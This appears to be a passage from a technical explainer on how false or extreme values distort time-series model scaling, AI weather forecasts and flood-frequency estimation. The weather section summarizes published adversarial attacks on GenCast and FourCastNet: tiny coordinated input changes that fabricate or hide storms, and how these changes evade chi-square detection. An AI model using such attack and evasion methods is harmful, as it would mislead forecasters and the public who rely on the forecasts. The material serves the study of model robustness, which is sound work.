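The median and MAD keep the ordinary readings at their proper size, but the spike now enters the network as 100, probably far outside anything in its training data. They also fail when more than half the values in a window are identical, as with rainfall in a dry month, because the MAD is then zero. They adapt late to real changes too, so if a series has run at 50 for 60 steps and at 80 for the last 40, the median is still 50.

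Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, and it has to happen before the mean and standard deviation are calculated. In a window of n values, no value can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, because a larger spike also increases the standard deviation. With 100 values the maximum is 9.95, so a rule that clips scaled values at 10 would never change a value, even a reading of a billion. The table instead uses a limit of 75, which is five robust standard deviations above the median. The drawback is that a real surge to 550 would also enter the model as 75.

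The *inverse hyperbolic sine*, ln(z + √(z² + 1)), leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones like a logarithm. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Chronos-2 applies it after standardizing. The transform then compresses the spike but can't restore the ordinary variation, which the inflated standard deviation has already shrunk. It also makes large predictions less precise. When the model inverts the transform, an error of 0.1 in the transformed value stays about 0.1 near zero but becomes about 10 near a standardized value of 100.

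Another approach is to compute the scale from only part of the window. Many foundation models cut the window into *patches*, short blocks of consecutive values, and learn to predict each patch from the earlier ones. During training, statistics from the whole window would give the model information about the patches it has to predict. Some models therefore scale each patch with running statistics, computed from the values up to and including that patch. Patches before the spike then keep their correct scale, but the model still converts its forecast back to the original units with the latest statistics, which the spike has inflated.

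Scaling by running statistics can also hide a trend. In a series that rises by 1 at each step, after t steps the mean is about t/2 and the standard deviation about t/√12, so the latest scaled value is always about √3. *Tiny-TSM* (Birkel, 2025) addresses this by also giving the network the step-by-step changes in the mean and in the logarithm of the standard deviation. If the 550 arrives last, the mean jumps by one pre-spike standard deviation and the logarithm by 2.3. A network could in principle learn to treat such jumps as a sign of bad data, though Birkel added these inputs to handle trends.

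Sorting values into bins limits how large a spike can look, but the bins still need a scale. If they divide the range between the window's minimum and maximum equally, one spike can push all the other values into a few bins. Suppose the correct readings lie between 35 and 65, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and an error of 500 turns one reading of 50 into 550. The correct readings would then share about six of 100 bins. Dividing by the mean absolute value is safer here, because the spike only raises it from 50 to 55. But if the series fluctuated around zero with the same standard deviation, the same error would more than double its mean absolute value.

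### What foundation models use

*Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya, 2026) classifies several current models by how they scale their input, and Ahmed and colleagues describe some older models. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Toto, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, scales its input.

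| Model | How it scales the input | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Mean absolute value of the window, then bins | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Lag-Llama | Median and interquartile range | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Chronos-2 | Whole-window mean and standard deviation, then inverse hyperbolic sine | Vilhes and colleagues |
| TiRex | Whole-window mean and standard deviation | Vilhes and colleagues |
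| TimesFM (original) | Mean and standard deviation of the first patch | Vilhes and colleagues |
| Moirai 2.0 | Mean and standard deviation of the first patches | Vilhes and colleagues |
| Toto | Running mean and standard deviation, with limits | Cohen and colleagues |
| Tiny-TSM | Running mean and standard deviation, plus their changes | Birkel |

Only Lag-Llama's scale withstands one arbitrarily large value at any position in the input. The original TimesFM is safe from a late spike but badly exposed to one in the first patch. Toto's limits let the running scale differ from the whole series' scale by a factor of ten billion in either direction, so they prevent numerical breakdown but are far too loose to stop a spike from inflating the scale tenfold.

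Vilhes and colleagues trained six versions of a 300-million-parameter model, using whole-window, first-patches or running statistics, each with and without the inverse hyperbolic sine. The transform helped with running statistics and hurt with first-patches statistics. On one error measure, with 512-value windows, it improved the average rank from 3.1 to 2.1 for running statistics and worsened it from 2.1 to 4.6 for first-patches statistics. In their view, this is because a series can drift far from its early level, and the transform then squeezes the later, correct values together. They used ordinary test data, so the ranking is weak evidence of which version best handles a false spike.

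### Robust scaling on real data

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, tested the median and MAD directly. They used DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, with windows of 336 values. These are some of the mean squared errors:

| Dataset and horizon | No rescaling | RevIN | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 96 steps | 13.28 | 104.02 | 12.92 |
| Electricity use, 720 steps | 24.97 | 36.77 | 24.91 |
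| Electricity transformers (ETTh2), 192 steps | 0.204 | 0.153 | 0.162 |
| Electricity transformers (ETTh2), 720 steps | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| Exchange rates, 720 steps | 0.346 | 0.842 | 0.797 |

In the first row, RevIN raised the error by 683%, and the robust version avoided this increase completely. The robust version also had the best average rank of the five methods compared. But it did worse than RevIN at three of the four horizons on the transformer data. On exchange rates at 720 steps, both kinds of rescaling more than doubled the error.

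Fu and Yang suggest that a spike is sometimes a signal. If it marks the start of a volatile period, a standard deviation that rises with the spike gives the forecast a more realistic scale than one that doesn't.

The 683% figure probably comes from a small number of windows. The mean absolute error, which gives less weight to very large misses, only doubled. On a random subset of the same test data, the mean squared error was nearly the same for RevIN (56.7) and the robust version (53.9). Berthelier and colleagues also found that RevIN helped greatly on electricity data, though with another model and unseen customers.

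It isn't clear that inflated standard deviations caused the failure, either. Fu and Yang also tried a "corrected" version that multiplies the MAD by the ratio of the standard deviation to the MAD. Taken literally, this gives back the standard deviation, so the method differs from RevIN only in using the median as its centre. Yet it also avoided the failure, with an error of 12.97. The average ratio in this dataset is above 100 million, which Fu and Yang read as a sign of extreme outliers. Windows in which most values are identical, with a MAD close to zero, seem a more likely cause.

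Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, combined the median and MAD with an adjustable version of the inverse hyperbolic sine, because subtracting and dividing can't change the shape of a distribution, so heavy tails stay heavy. They tested six forecasters on exchange rates and four electricity transformer datasets, at three horizons each. Their method beat RevIN in 83 of the 90 combinations and reduced mean squared error by 0.056 on average. When it did worse, the difference was usually tiny, such as 0.4420 against RevIN's 0.4413 for one forecaster at 720 steps.

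About a quarter of that average gain comes from one combination, TimesNet on exchange rates at 720 steps, where RevIN's results varied greatly between training runs. Zhang and Xiao also tuned the shape of their transform separately for each combination, with dozens of trials on validation data. They had to tune it this way because the shape drifted back to ordinary linear scaling when the network learned it during training. Some of the advantage over RevIN may therefore come from the tuning.

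### Planted outliers and attacks

The results above concern values that were already in the data. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, instead planted outliers at random in a sine wave. They compared Chronos, which sorts input values into bins, with Chronos-Bolt, a related model that takes continuous values. When the outliers were few and fairly small, Chronos forecast better because its bins made them less extreme. In Chronos-Bolt, large outliers dominated the network's internal representation of the input, and the forecasts got worse as the outliers grew. But Chronos was less consistent, since it sometimes treated the outliers as part of the pattern and included an outlier in its forecast.

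Simulated sensor faults did much less harm. When Zhao and colleagues added a short spike or burst to one series and distorted its timing, the average error of their 21 models changed by −1% to 18%. For TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, it rose by 8%, 3% and 2%. Most forecasters can evidently tolerate a brief fault of moderate size, whatever their scaling.

Neither experiment involved an adversary, and the attacks on foundation models don't isolate the effect of scaling, because Zhang and colleagues compared whole models that differ in many other ways. They also limited how far each value could move, which rules out a spike like the 550. If no value can move by more than one standard deviation, the standard deviation of the whole window can at most double. TimesFM might be more vulnerable, because an attacker could multiply the scale of an unusually quiet first patch many times over within the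 same limit. No published experiment seems to have tested this, or to have attacked one model under several different scalings.

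## False and hidden extremes in AI weather forecasts

Inputs that look ordinary can still produce an extreme forecast. AI weather models take in millions of values at once, and small changes to many of them can together make a model predict a false storm or miss a real one.

### How observations become a starting state

A global weather model needs a temperature, a pressure, a wind and several other values at every point of a grid that covers the Earth. Most grid points have no instrument nearby. *Data assimilation* fills the grid by combining recent measurements with a *background*, which is a short forecast from the previous starting state. For a single temperature, the calculation is a weighted average:

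analysis = background + K × (observation − background), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the background and the observation. If the background is 18 °C, a station reads 22 °C, and both are typically off by 1 °C, then K is 0.5 and the analysis is 20 °C. If the station is typically off by 2 °C, K drops to 0.2 and the analysis is 18.8 °C. A real system solves for millions of values together, so each reading also adjusts nearby points and related variables. Weather centres reject readings that disagree too much with the background or with nearby readings, so one heated thermometer at an airport would have little effect on a global forecast.

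The finished grid, called the *analysis*, is the forecast's edge in time. Most AI weather models still start from one, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). Google's model GenCast reads two, the latest and the one from 12 hours earlier, and no older data that could expose an error in them. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, such errors grow. *HealDA* (2026), which introduces an AI assimilation system, uses the standard approximation for small errors:

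error after time t ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

The rate λ is how fast the atmosphere itself amplifies small differences, and δλ is the extra growth that flaws in the model cause.

### Fabricating extremes in GenCast

GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the two analyses, to produce a forecast of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. It then feeds that forecast back in to predict further ahead. Repeating the process with different noise gives an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

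Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested whether altering GenCast's inputs could make it forecast false extremes. They drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, gave each a random date in 2022, and altered the two input analyses from two days before that date. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by data assimilation. The attack adapts projected gradient descent to GenCast's many noise-removing steps.

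| Variable | Added noise needed for a false extreme | Average increase in the forecast at the maximum of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 12-hour average | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm |

The extra wind alone is close to hurricane force. An "extreme" is a departure from the normal value for the place and date that exceeds a fixed threshold. Imgrund and colleagues set the threshold by taking the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures at each grid point and averaging it over the globe, so Suez and Ho Chi Minh City have the same threshold for rain. The results come from ensembles of only five members on a one-degree grid, with points about 111 km apart at the equator. Google offers the successor model, WeatherNext 2, on a 0.25-degree grid for operational use and describes its one-degree version as "mini".

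#### What the percentages measure

The paper's abstract misleadingly says the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. The attack slightly changes every value in two global states, each with more than five million values. The percentages seem to measure how much the attack increases the noise already in the data. The squares of independent errors add, so if the natural error has size 1 and the attack adds changes of size p, the total is √(1 + p²). Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack and give its original limit as p = 0.07 in normalized units. That makes the total about 1.0025, which would match the 0.25%.

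If this reading is right and the background temperature is typically off by 1 °C, the strongest attack typically changes each temperature by 0.07 °C, and creating a false temperature extreme takes a change of about 0.04 °C. Both changes are still tiny, but 0.07 °C is 28 times 0.25% of a degree.

#### Why tiny changes add up

Random noise of this size changes a forecast very little, because its effects mostly cancel. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) notes that small unstructured changes to the inputs produce ensembles of AI forecasts with too little spread.

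An attacker can instead make the effects add up. With the mean of 100 readings, coordinated errors did 10 times as much harm as random ones. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 3,200 for a linear model with 10 million inputs. It is only a rough guide for GenCast, because the model isn't linear and the attack has a separate limit for each variable. But it explains how changes of a few hundredths of a degree could move a forecast by 20 degrees without any single input looking odd.

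### Concealing real extremes

The runner-up limits the damage from hiding a sample's maximum, but a forecasting model has no runner-up to fall back on. Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide three historical events from GenCast by altering the analyses two and a half days before each peak:

- Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The altered forecast had no rain in the target region. In the steps leading up to it, the storm released its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, which is a believable sequence.
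- For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack targeted only the eastern part, but the extreme heat disappeared from neighbouring areas too. It also overshot, with forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the peak of a summer heat wave. A forecaster would surely question that.
- For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind at the landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another site. The whole storm track shifted to the second site, including the centre of low pressure, which the attack hadn't targeted directly.

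These three cases were hand-picked, so they show that concealment is possible but not how often it would work. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) also produces false cyclone tracks, but mainly by altering the finished forecast that storm-tracking software reads.

### Would anyone notice?

Imgrund and colleagues tried to detect the attack with a chi-square test, which checks whether the data vary more than they should. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it knows the natural variance exactly and that this variance never changes. The test still detected only 3.07% of the attacks that produced a false wind extreme, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. Two older attacks on diffusion models needed much more noise, and the test detected them more than 95% of the time in five of six cases.

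The low rates depend on how many independent values the test can pool. With the 65,160 grid points of one variable at one height, the measured variance typically differs from the true variance by √(2/65,160), or 0.55%, even without an attack. A 0.08% rise in noise increases the variance by only 0.16%, which is too small to distinguish from that scatter. Pooling five million values would cut the scatter to about 0.06%, and the test would often detect the attack. However, errors at neighbouring grid points tend to be similar, so five million values contain far fewer than five million independent errors.

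A variance test also does not measure where the changes are, and their pattern may reveal an attack. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried several older attacks on a regional model. One method, when it produced false rain over Iowa, visibly changed inputs far from its target and altered how closely neighbouring values resembled each other. The researchers' own method hides more of the change in fine-scale detail, so attackers can adapt to such checks as well.

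Ueyama and colleagues found similar signs in the GenCast attack, which they used as a comparison when studying whether small, physically possible interventions could reduce heavy rain. On 219 extreme rain events from 2022, the attack cut the forecast rain by 95% by changing only temperature and wind 12 hours before the target time. But the changes were largest high in the atmosphere, which has limited influence on this kind of rain, and in some cases the rain vanished without any increase nearby. The attack also disturbed forecasts elsewhere. It scored between 0.47 and 0.58 on a measure where 1 means that the pattern of extreme rain outside the target is unchanged.

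Even so, a plausibility check might not stop a determined attacker. Ueyama and colleagues' own method keeps the altered state close to normal weather, as modeled by GenCast. At its strongest setting, the method still cut the rain by 85%, and its score outside the target was about 0.96.

### Real instability or a flaw in the model?

Some of the sensitivity may come from the atmosphere itself. Meteorologists have long used physics models to find the small changes that grow fastest, and an accurate AI model ought to be sensitive to them too. Other good models should respond to the attack in much the same way if it works through real instabilities, but be mostly unaffected if it exploits quirks of GenCast.

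Ueyama and colleagues fed changes designed for GenCast into GraphCast, an older Google model with a different design:

| Method | Rain reduction in GenCast | Rain reduction in GraphCast | Extreme points removed in GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast attack | 95% | 48% | 81% |
| Ueyama and colleagues, strongest setting | 85% | 56% | 89% |

About half of the attack's effect carried over from one model to the other, which suggests a mixture of the two explanations. But both models learned from the same kind of reconstructed weather data, so they may share some quirks. Trying the attack on a physics model would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published one. Ueyama and colleagues point out that this wouldn't be straightforward, because physics models need a balanced starting state, in which winds, temperatures and pressures are consistent with one another. Changes that upset this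 balance may die out quickly.

### An attack on FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked NVIDIA's AI model FourCastNet with a method called WAAPO. They too assumed full knowledge of the model and changed the starting state directly. They aimed to make a 24-hour forecast resemble conditions 120 hours ahead. They first changed all 20 variables, then only the temperature near the ground, and then only that temperature over part of South America. WAAPO's penalties kept the changes smooth and the values within a normal range.

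Changing the temperature alone worked almost as well as changing everything. The regional attack disturbed the forecast for South America but didn't reproduce the target temperatures, perhaps because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions. The evidence is mostly maps of individual forecasts, so there is no success rate to compare with the results from the 100 sites in the GenCast study.

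Arif and colleagues stress that their changes were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. The total change was 0.565 times the size of the noise in the temperature attack and 0.105 times in the regional one. But the noise covers all 20 variables across the globe, while the temperature attack alters only one of them, so each altered temperature changes by about 0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5 times as much as it would under the noise. The regional attack alters only about one value in 350, so each altered value changes by about twice as much as under the noise. If the reported figures are accurate, these changes are much easier to spot than those in the GenCast attack.

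### What assimilation might remove

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the model fully, because Google has published the code and trained weights of GenCast, GraphCast and WeatherNext 2. Attacking a secret model by trial and error would be very slow. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries to a model that runs every 12 hours would take 500 days. An attacker could instead develop the changes on a public model and hope that they also work on the secret one, with a loss of effect like the one between GenCast and GraphCast.

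It is much harder to justify assuming that an attacker can edit the analysis directly. Someone with access to that finished grid has already broken into the weather centre, and could perhaps edit the forecast too. Imgrund and colleagues instead consider an attacker who controls a single polar-orbiting satellite, perhaps its own operator. They assume that each satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error, because about 100 feed ECMWF's system, and they set their limit below that.

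However, a satellite measures radiation, so its operator can't set the wind or temperature at each grid point independently. Its data are also combined with data from many other sources. Suppose the background and the observations each get half the weight, and the attacker's satellite gets a hundredth of the observations' share. Falsifying its temperatures by 1 °C then shifts the first analysis by 0.005 °C. If the attacker continues, the background carries earlier errors forward and the shift levels off at 0.01 °C, ignoring any growth or decay during the short forecasts between analyses. Reaching the 0.04 °C needed for a false temperature extreme would require readings that are wrong by about 4 °C, or four times the typical background error, which quality control would have a fair chance of catching.

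If the published percentages are instead the size of each change, a change of 0.08% of a degree would be enough, and the satellite's readings would need to be wrong by only 0.08 °C. The practical threat therefore depends heavily on what the percentages mean, which the paper leaves unclear. A satellite may also have far more than 1% of the weight over an ocean with few other measurements.

Assimilation would probably blur the pattern too, since it spreads each correction over neighbouring points and adjusts related variables together. The attacker also has to calculate the changes in advance, from a forecast of the current state, and update them as new forecasts come out. The attack might still work, but no published experiment seems to have passed falsified satellite readings through a working assimilation system, so how much of the effect would survive is unknown.

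Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources, partly because nobody has yet built a weather model with a guaranteed limit on how much small input changes can alter its forecasts. An attack on the finished grid doesn't justify so broad a recommendation. Imgrund and colleagues also doubt that checking AI forecasts against a physics model would be enough. If forecasters only run the check when the AI model predicts an extreme, they won't run it when an attack hides a storm. Comparing the two models on every forecast would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show which model was wrong when they disagreed.

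### Models that read raw observations

Some newer systems leave out conventional assimilation. Aardvark Weather and ECMWF's GraphDOP learn to forecast directly from observations, and Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also uses raw observations. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that such a model constructs its own picture of the atmosphere. According to *FuXiWeather2* (2026), some systems that turn observations into a starting state also discard the background forecast to simplify training. Without it, they can't make the comparison that pulls a false 22 °C back towards 18 °C. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), which describes a regional system of this type, lists noisy and sparse observations as a significant challenge even without an attacker.

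These models spare an attacker the difficulty of working through assimilation, the step that turns satellite observations into gridded data. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could calculate directly how the forecast responds to each observation. The attacker could still change only the observations under their control. In a linear model that relies equally on all its inputs, someone who controls 1% of them can move the forecast only 1% as far as someone who controls them all, with the same limit on each change. But a trained model may rely more on some inputs than others, and an attacker who controls those inputs could move the forecast further. Assimilation sets each source's weight from its estimated error, whereas a neural network could learn to depend heavily on one satellite because it was reliable in the training data.

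No one seems to have published an attack test on a model of this kind, and no forecasting centre appears to have formally responded to the GenCast study, though Imgrund and colleagues contacted GenCast's developers. The closest thing to a response is *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review by four scientists, one of whom works on AI forecasting at ECMWF. They consider the risks fairly manageable for now because existing checks can usually catch tampering at a single station. They worry more about small, plausible changes at many stations at once, which are hard to detect with current quality control, and about models that skip assimilation and so lose one of the filters.

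## Extrapolating from the largest observations: floods and heat records

An engineer designing a flood wall to withstand the 100-year flood may have only fifty years of river records, which probably don't include a flood that large. Engineers usually fit a curve to the largest observations and extend it to levels nobody has measured. A false value among those observations, whether too high or too low, can change how the curve bends, and the resulting error grows the further the curve extends.

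### Yearly maxima and threshold excesses

The classic method keeps only the largest value from each year and fits the *generalized extreme value distribution*, or GEV, to these maxima. Averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve. In a similar way, if the maxima of large blocks of independent values settle into any stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern is a GEV. The probability that a year's maximum is at most x is

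F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, the scale σ sets how much they vary, and the shape ξ sets how quickly very large values become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. Researchers have also fitted this distribution to language model scores to forecast rare behaviour.

The *return level* for T years is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting F(x) to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives

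z_T = μ + (σ/ξ) × { [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

or μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] when ξ is 0. If ξ is negative, the distribution also has an upper bound at μ − σ/ξ, and the probability of anything higher is zero. With a location of 100 and a scale of 20, the results are:

| Shape | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 136 | 160 | 175 | 200 |
| 0 | 145 | 192 | 238 | none |
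| 0.2 | 157 | 251 | 398 | none |

The three 10-year levels are fairly close together, so it is hard to tell from fifty years of data which shape is right, but the 1,000-year levels differ by more than a factor of two. If an engineer builds a wall for a flood of 192 and the true shape is 0.2, the river will overtop it about once every 27 years.

The other standard method uses every observation above a high threshold, so it can include several floods from a wet year and none from a dry one. It fits the *generalized Pareto distribution* to the excesses, the amounts by which these observations exceed the threshold. The probability that an excess is at most y is

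1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is the scale and ξ plays the same role as in the GEV. This method uses more of the data, but the forecaster has to choose the threshold.

### How one large value changes the shape

Forecasters often fit these distributions by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose 49 yearly maxima come from a GEV with location 100, scale 20 and shape 0, and a faulty gauge records the fiftieth as 300. The chance of a maximum above 300 is about 1 in 22,000 per year with shape 0 and about 1 in 240 with shape 0.2. A higher shape therefore makes the false value much more probable, but it fits the other 49 slightly worse.

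The best compromise is a shape parameter of roughly 0.1, which raises the 100-year level from 192 to about 220. The same false value would raise the mean of the 50 maxima by only about 4 units.

Maximum likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probability densities at the observations. As a density approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a single improbable value can outweigh all the others. *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (Ruckdeschel and Horbenko, 2010) shows that, for threshold excesses, the influence function of the maximum likelihood estimator is unbounded for both the shape and the scale. The estimator's breakdown point is 1/n, the same as the mean's.

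The influence grows slowly if the data already have a heavy upper tail. For a positive shape and a very large false excess x, the influence on the shape is roughly

[(1 + ξ)²/ξ²] × ln(1 + ξx/β)

With a true shape of 0.2 and 1,000 excesses, making the false value ten times larger adds only about 0.08 to the fitted shape. But when the true shape is 0, the same theory gives an influence of z²/2 − 2z + 1, where z = x/β. The influence then grows with the square of the false value, so an absurd reading distorts the fit more in data that normally contain few extremes.

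In one simulation, Ruckdeschel and Horbenko drew samples of 40 excesses from a distribution with shape 0.7 and scale 1, then replaced about 8% of the values with 10 billion. This raised the combined bias of the maximum likelihood estimates of shape and scale from 0.09 to 62. The bias of the best robust methods stayed near 0.4.

Leaving out the few largest values as a precaution protects against only as many false values as the forecaster leaves out. On clean samples of 40, leaving out about the four largest also made the mean squared error four times as large as that of ordinary maximum likelihood, and the fitted shape was clearly too low.

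Better robust methods also lose accuracy on clean data. The one that Ruckdeschel and Horbenko recommend when the amount of contamination is unknown has an efficiency of 68% on such data, which means that in large samples maximum likelihood needs only 68% as many observations to be equally accurate. Statisticians often tune robust methods to lose only 5% of efficiency, but under heavy contamination a method tuned that way could have about seven times the mean squared error of the best available method.

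### Giving improbable values less weight

Another approach is to reduce the weight of improbable values gradually. Huet and Prosdocimi (2025), in *Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, did this for yearly maxima by minimizing the *density power divergence*, a measure of the distance between the data and a fitted distribution. If f is the density of the GEV with given parameters, their method chooses the parameters that minimize

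∫ f(x)^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) × (average of f(Xᵢ)^α over the observations Xᵢ)

The second part rewards a distribution for high density where the observations lie, and the first penalizes it for concentrating too much density in a narrow range. Unlike a logarithm, f^α can't fall below zero, so a very improbable observation can worsen the score only by a limited amount. Huet and Prosdocimi prove that the influence function is bounded whenever α is above 0.

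The tuning parameter α controls the trade-off. As α approaches 0, the method becomes maximum likelihood, and at α = 1 it minimizes the squared difference between the densities. In effect, each observation gets a weight proportional to f^α. For the GEV with location 100, scale 20 and shape 0, the weights relative to an observation of 100 are:

| Observation | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
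| 192, a true 100-year flood | 100% | 70% | 34% |
| 300, the false reading | 100% | 41% | 7% |

With α = 0.3, the false reading loses almost all its weight, but the true flood also loses two thirds of its weight. The method weights readings only by how probable they are, so it cannot distinguish the false reading from the true one.

Huet and Prosdocimi measured how much accuracy the robust method loses on clean data by drawing samples of 100 values and calculating the area between the true and fitted cumulative curves. With α = 0.1 and shapes between −0.4 and 0.4, the average error of maximum likelihood was 96% to 100% of the robust method's, so the robust method lost very little. With α = 0.3, the figure was 91% for a shape of 0.2 and 84% for a shape of 0.4. The loss was much greater when α was high and the tail was very heavy, with a figure of only 23% at α = 0.8 and a shape of 0.8.

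This measure covers the whole distribution, so a small loss doesn't guarantee an equally small loss in the 100-year level.

They also replaced about 10% of the data with values from a different GEV distribution. When that distribution was wider or had a heavier tail, maximum likelihood became much less accurate, while the robust method remained fairly stable. The best α depends on how much of the data is false, which a forecaster rarely knows. Huet and Prosdocimi suggest fixing it at 0.05 or 0.1 and leave a systematic way of choosing it to future work.

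### Why the smallest maxima matter too

Falsely low values can also distort an estimate of the 100-year flood, because the GEV has a very thin lower tail. In the example with shape 0, the chance that a year's maximum stays below 40 is about 2 in a billion, far less than the chance that it exceeds 300, even though 40 is much closer to the typical value. If a record contains a maximum of 40, maximum likelihood has to widen the distribution. The wider distribution would then produce too many very high values, so maximum likelihood also lowers the shape.

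Simpson and Northrop (2025), in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*, analysed the highest ozone level recorded each year from 1998 to 2024 in Plymouth, in southwest England. The station recorded data on only 105 days in 2001 and 50 days in 2006, and these two years have the lowest maxima. The readings may all be correct, but the highest reading on 50 days is probably lower than the true maximum for the year.

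Levels are in micrograms per cubic metre:

| Fit | Scale | Shape | 100-year level | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 maxima as recorded | 25.5 | −0.28 | 192 | 179 to 255 |
| Without 2001 and 2006 | 17.8 | 0.04 | 217 | 180 to 658 |
| All 27, adjusted for missing days | 18.8 | 0.00 | 216 | 181 to 370 |

Two low values out of 27 reduce the 100-year level by more than 20 units. They also create an upper bound at about 218, so under the first fit ozone can barely exceed the 100-year level from the other two fits. The first fit also has the narrowest confidence interval, which could give a forecaster false confidence in it.

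Simpson and Northrop's adjustment treats a year with missing days as a smaller block. If G(z) is the probability that the maximum of a complete year is at most z, then for a year with nᵢ of n days recorded they use

G(z)^(nᵢ/n)

For 2006, the exponent is 50/365, or about 0.14. A low maximum is much less surprising in such a short year, so it no longer distorts the fit. Dropping the two years gives a similar estimate but a much wider interval, because only 25 maxima remain.

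The same problem had little effect on a longer record. Simpson and Northrop also studied sea surges at Brest, in France, between 1846 and 2007. About 9% of the daily data were missing, but adjusting for this raised the estimated 100-year surge only from 104.2 to 104.5 cm. Most of the years were complete, and the maxima in the years with the largest gaps weren't unusually low.

The adjustment assumes that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on its size. This assumption could fail badly for rivers, because a large flood may destroy the gauge. The record would then lack the value that matters most, and counting the missing days wouldn't reveal how high the water rose.

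### Low floods in the US guidelines

US federal agencies estimate flood risk with Bulletin 17C, the current version of the US Geological Survey (USGS) *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*. Its method fits a log-Pearson Type III distribution, rather than the GEV, to yearly peak flows by matching the mean, standard deviation and skewness of their logarithms.

Taking logarithms makes small floods more influential. If a typical yearly peak is 1,000 cubic feet per second, a peak of 10 is as far below it on the logarithmic scale as a peak of 100,000 is above it. A peak of zero has no finite logarithm. Skewness depends on the cubes of the deviations, so a few nearly dry years can strongly affect the estimated size of rare floods, even though they may have little to do with how a large flood forms. The bulletin calls these small peaks *potentially influential low floods*.

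#### The multiple Grubbs-Beck test

The previous version, Bulletin 17B, used the Grubbs-Beck test to detect low outliers. The test checks whether a value lies too many standard deviations below the mean. Several low floods can increase the standard deviation so much that the test flags none of them, just as a spike in an input window can go undetected because it inflates the scale.

The *multiple Grubbs-Beck test* avoids this by comparing a low value with the values above it. To test the tenth-smallest flood, for example, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the floods from the eleventh-smallest upwards, so the ten smallest don't affect either figure. If the tenth-smallest is too low to fit with the rest, the test flags it and the nine below it. The test searches the lower half of the record, so it can flag up to half of the data.

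#### "Less than" instead of deleted

Bulletin 17C keeps each flagged flood in the record as "less than" a threshold, the smallest flood that passed the test. The flagged flood's exact value no longer matters, but the year still counts as one without a large flood.

*Evaluation of Recommended Revisions to Bulletin 17B* (Cohn, Barth and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Orestimba Creek in California, which has an 82-year record from 1932 to 2013. The creek didn't flow in 12 of those years, and the test flagged 18 more years with peaks below 782 cubic feet per second. The flows of interest for flood planning were between 4,000 and 15,000. Deleting all 30 years would leave 52, and a flood that happened once in 82 years would look like one that happened once in 52.

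The logarithm of "less than 782" isn't a single number, so the ordinary formulas for the mean and skewness no longer work. Bulletin 17C uses the *Expected Moments Algorithm*:

1. Start with a provisional distribution.
2. Use it to calculate what each "less than" year would contribute, on average, to the mean, standard deviation and skewness.
3. Combine these contributions with the known floods and fit the distribution again.
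4. Repeat until the parameters stop changing.

Cohn and colleagues compared the old and new procedures in simulations and on 82 real records, some chosen because they were difficult. By mean squared error, the new procedure generally did as well as the old one and sometimes much better. At 13 of the 82 sites, the test flagged more than a quarter of the observations. Flagging that many may be sensible for a desert creek, but it leaves even fewer exact values for estimating rare floods.

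The *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* treat very high floods differently. In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, about 35 times the second-largest flood in a gauge record of less than half a century. According to the guidelines, historical and geological evidence suggests that this may be the largest flood in more than 900 years. An analyst can therefore keep the 1965 flood in the data and add that the creek stayed below about 140,000 cubic feet per second in the earlier centuries, which lowers the estimated frequency of such a flood.

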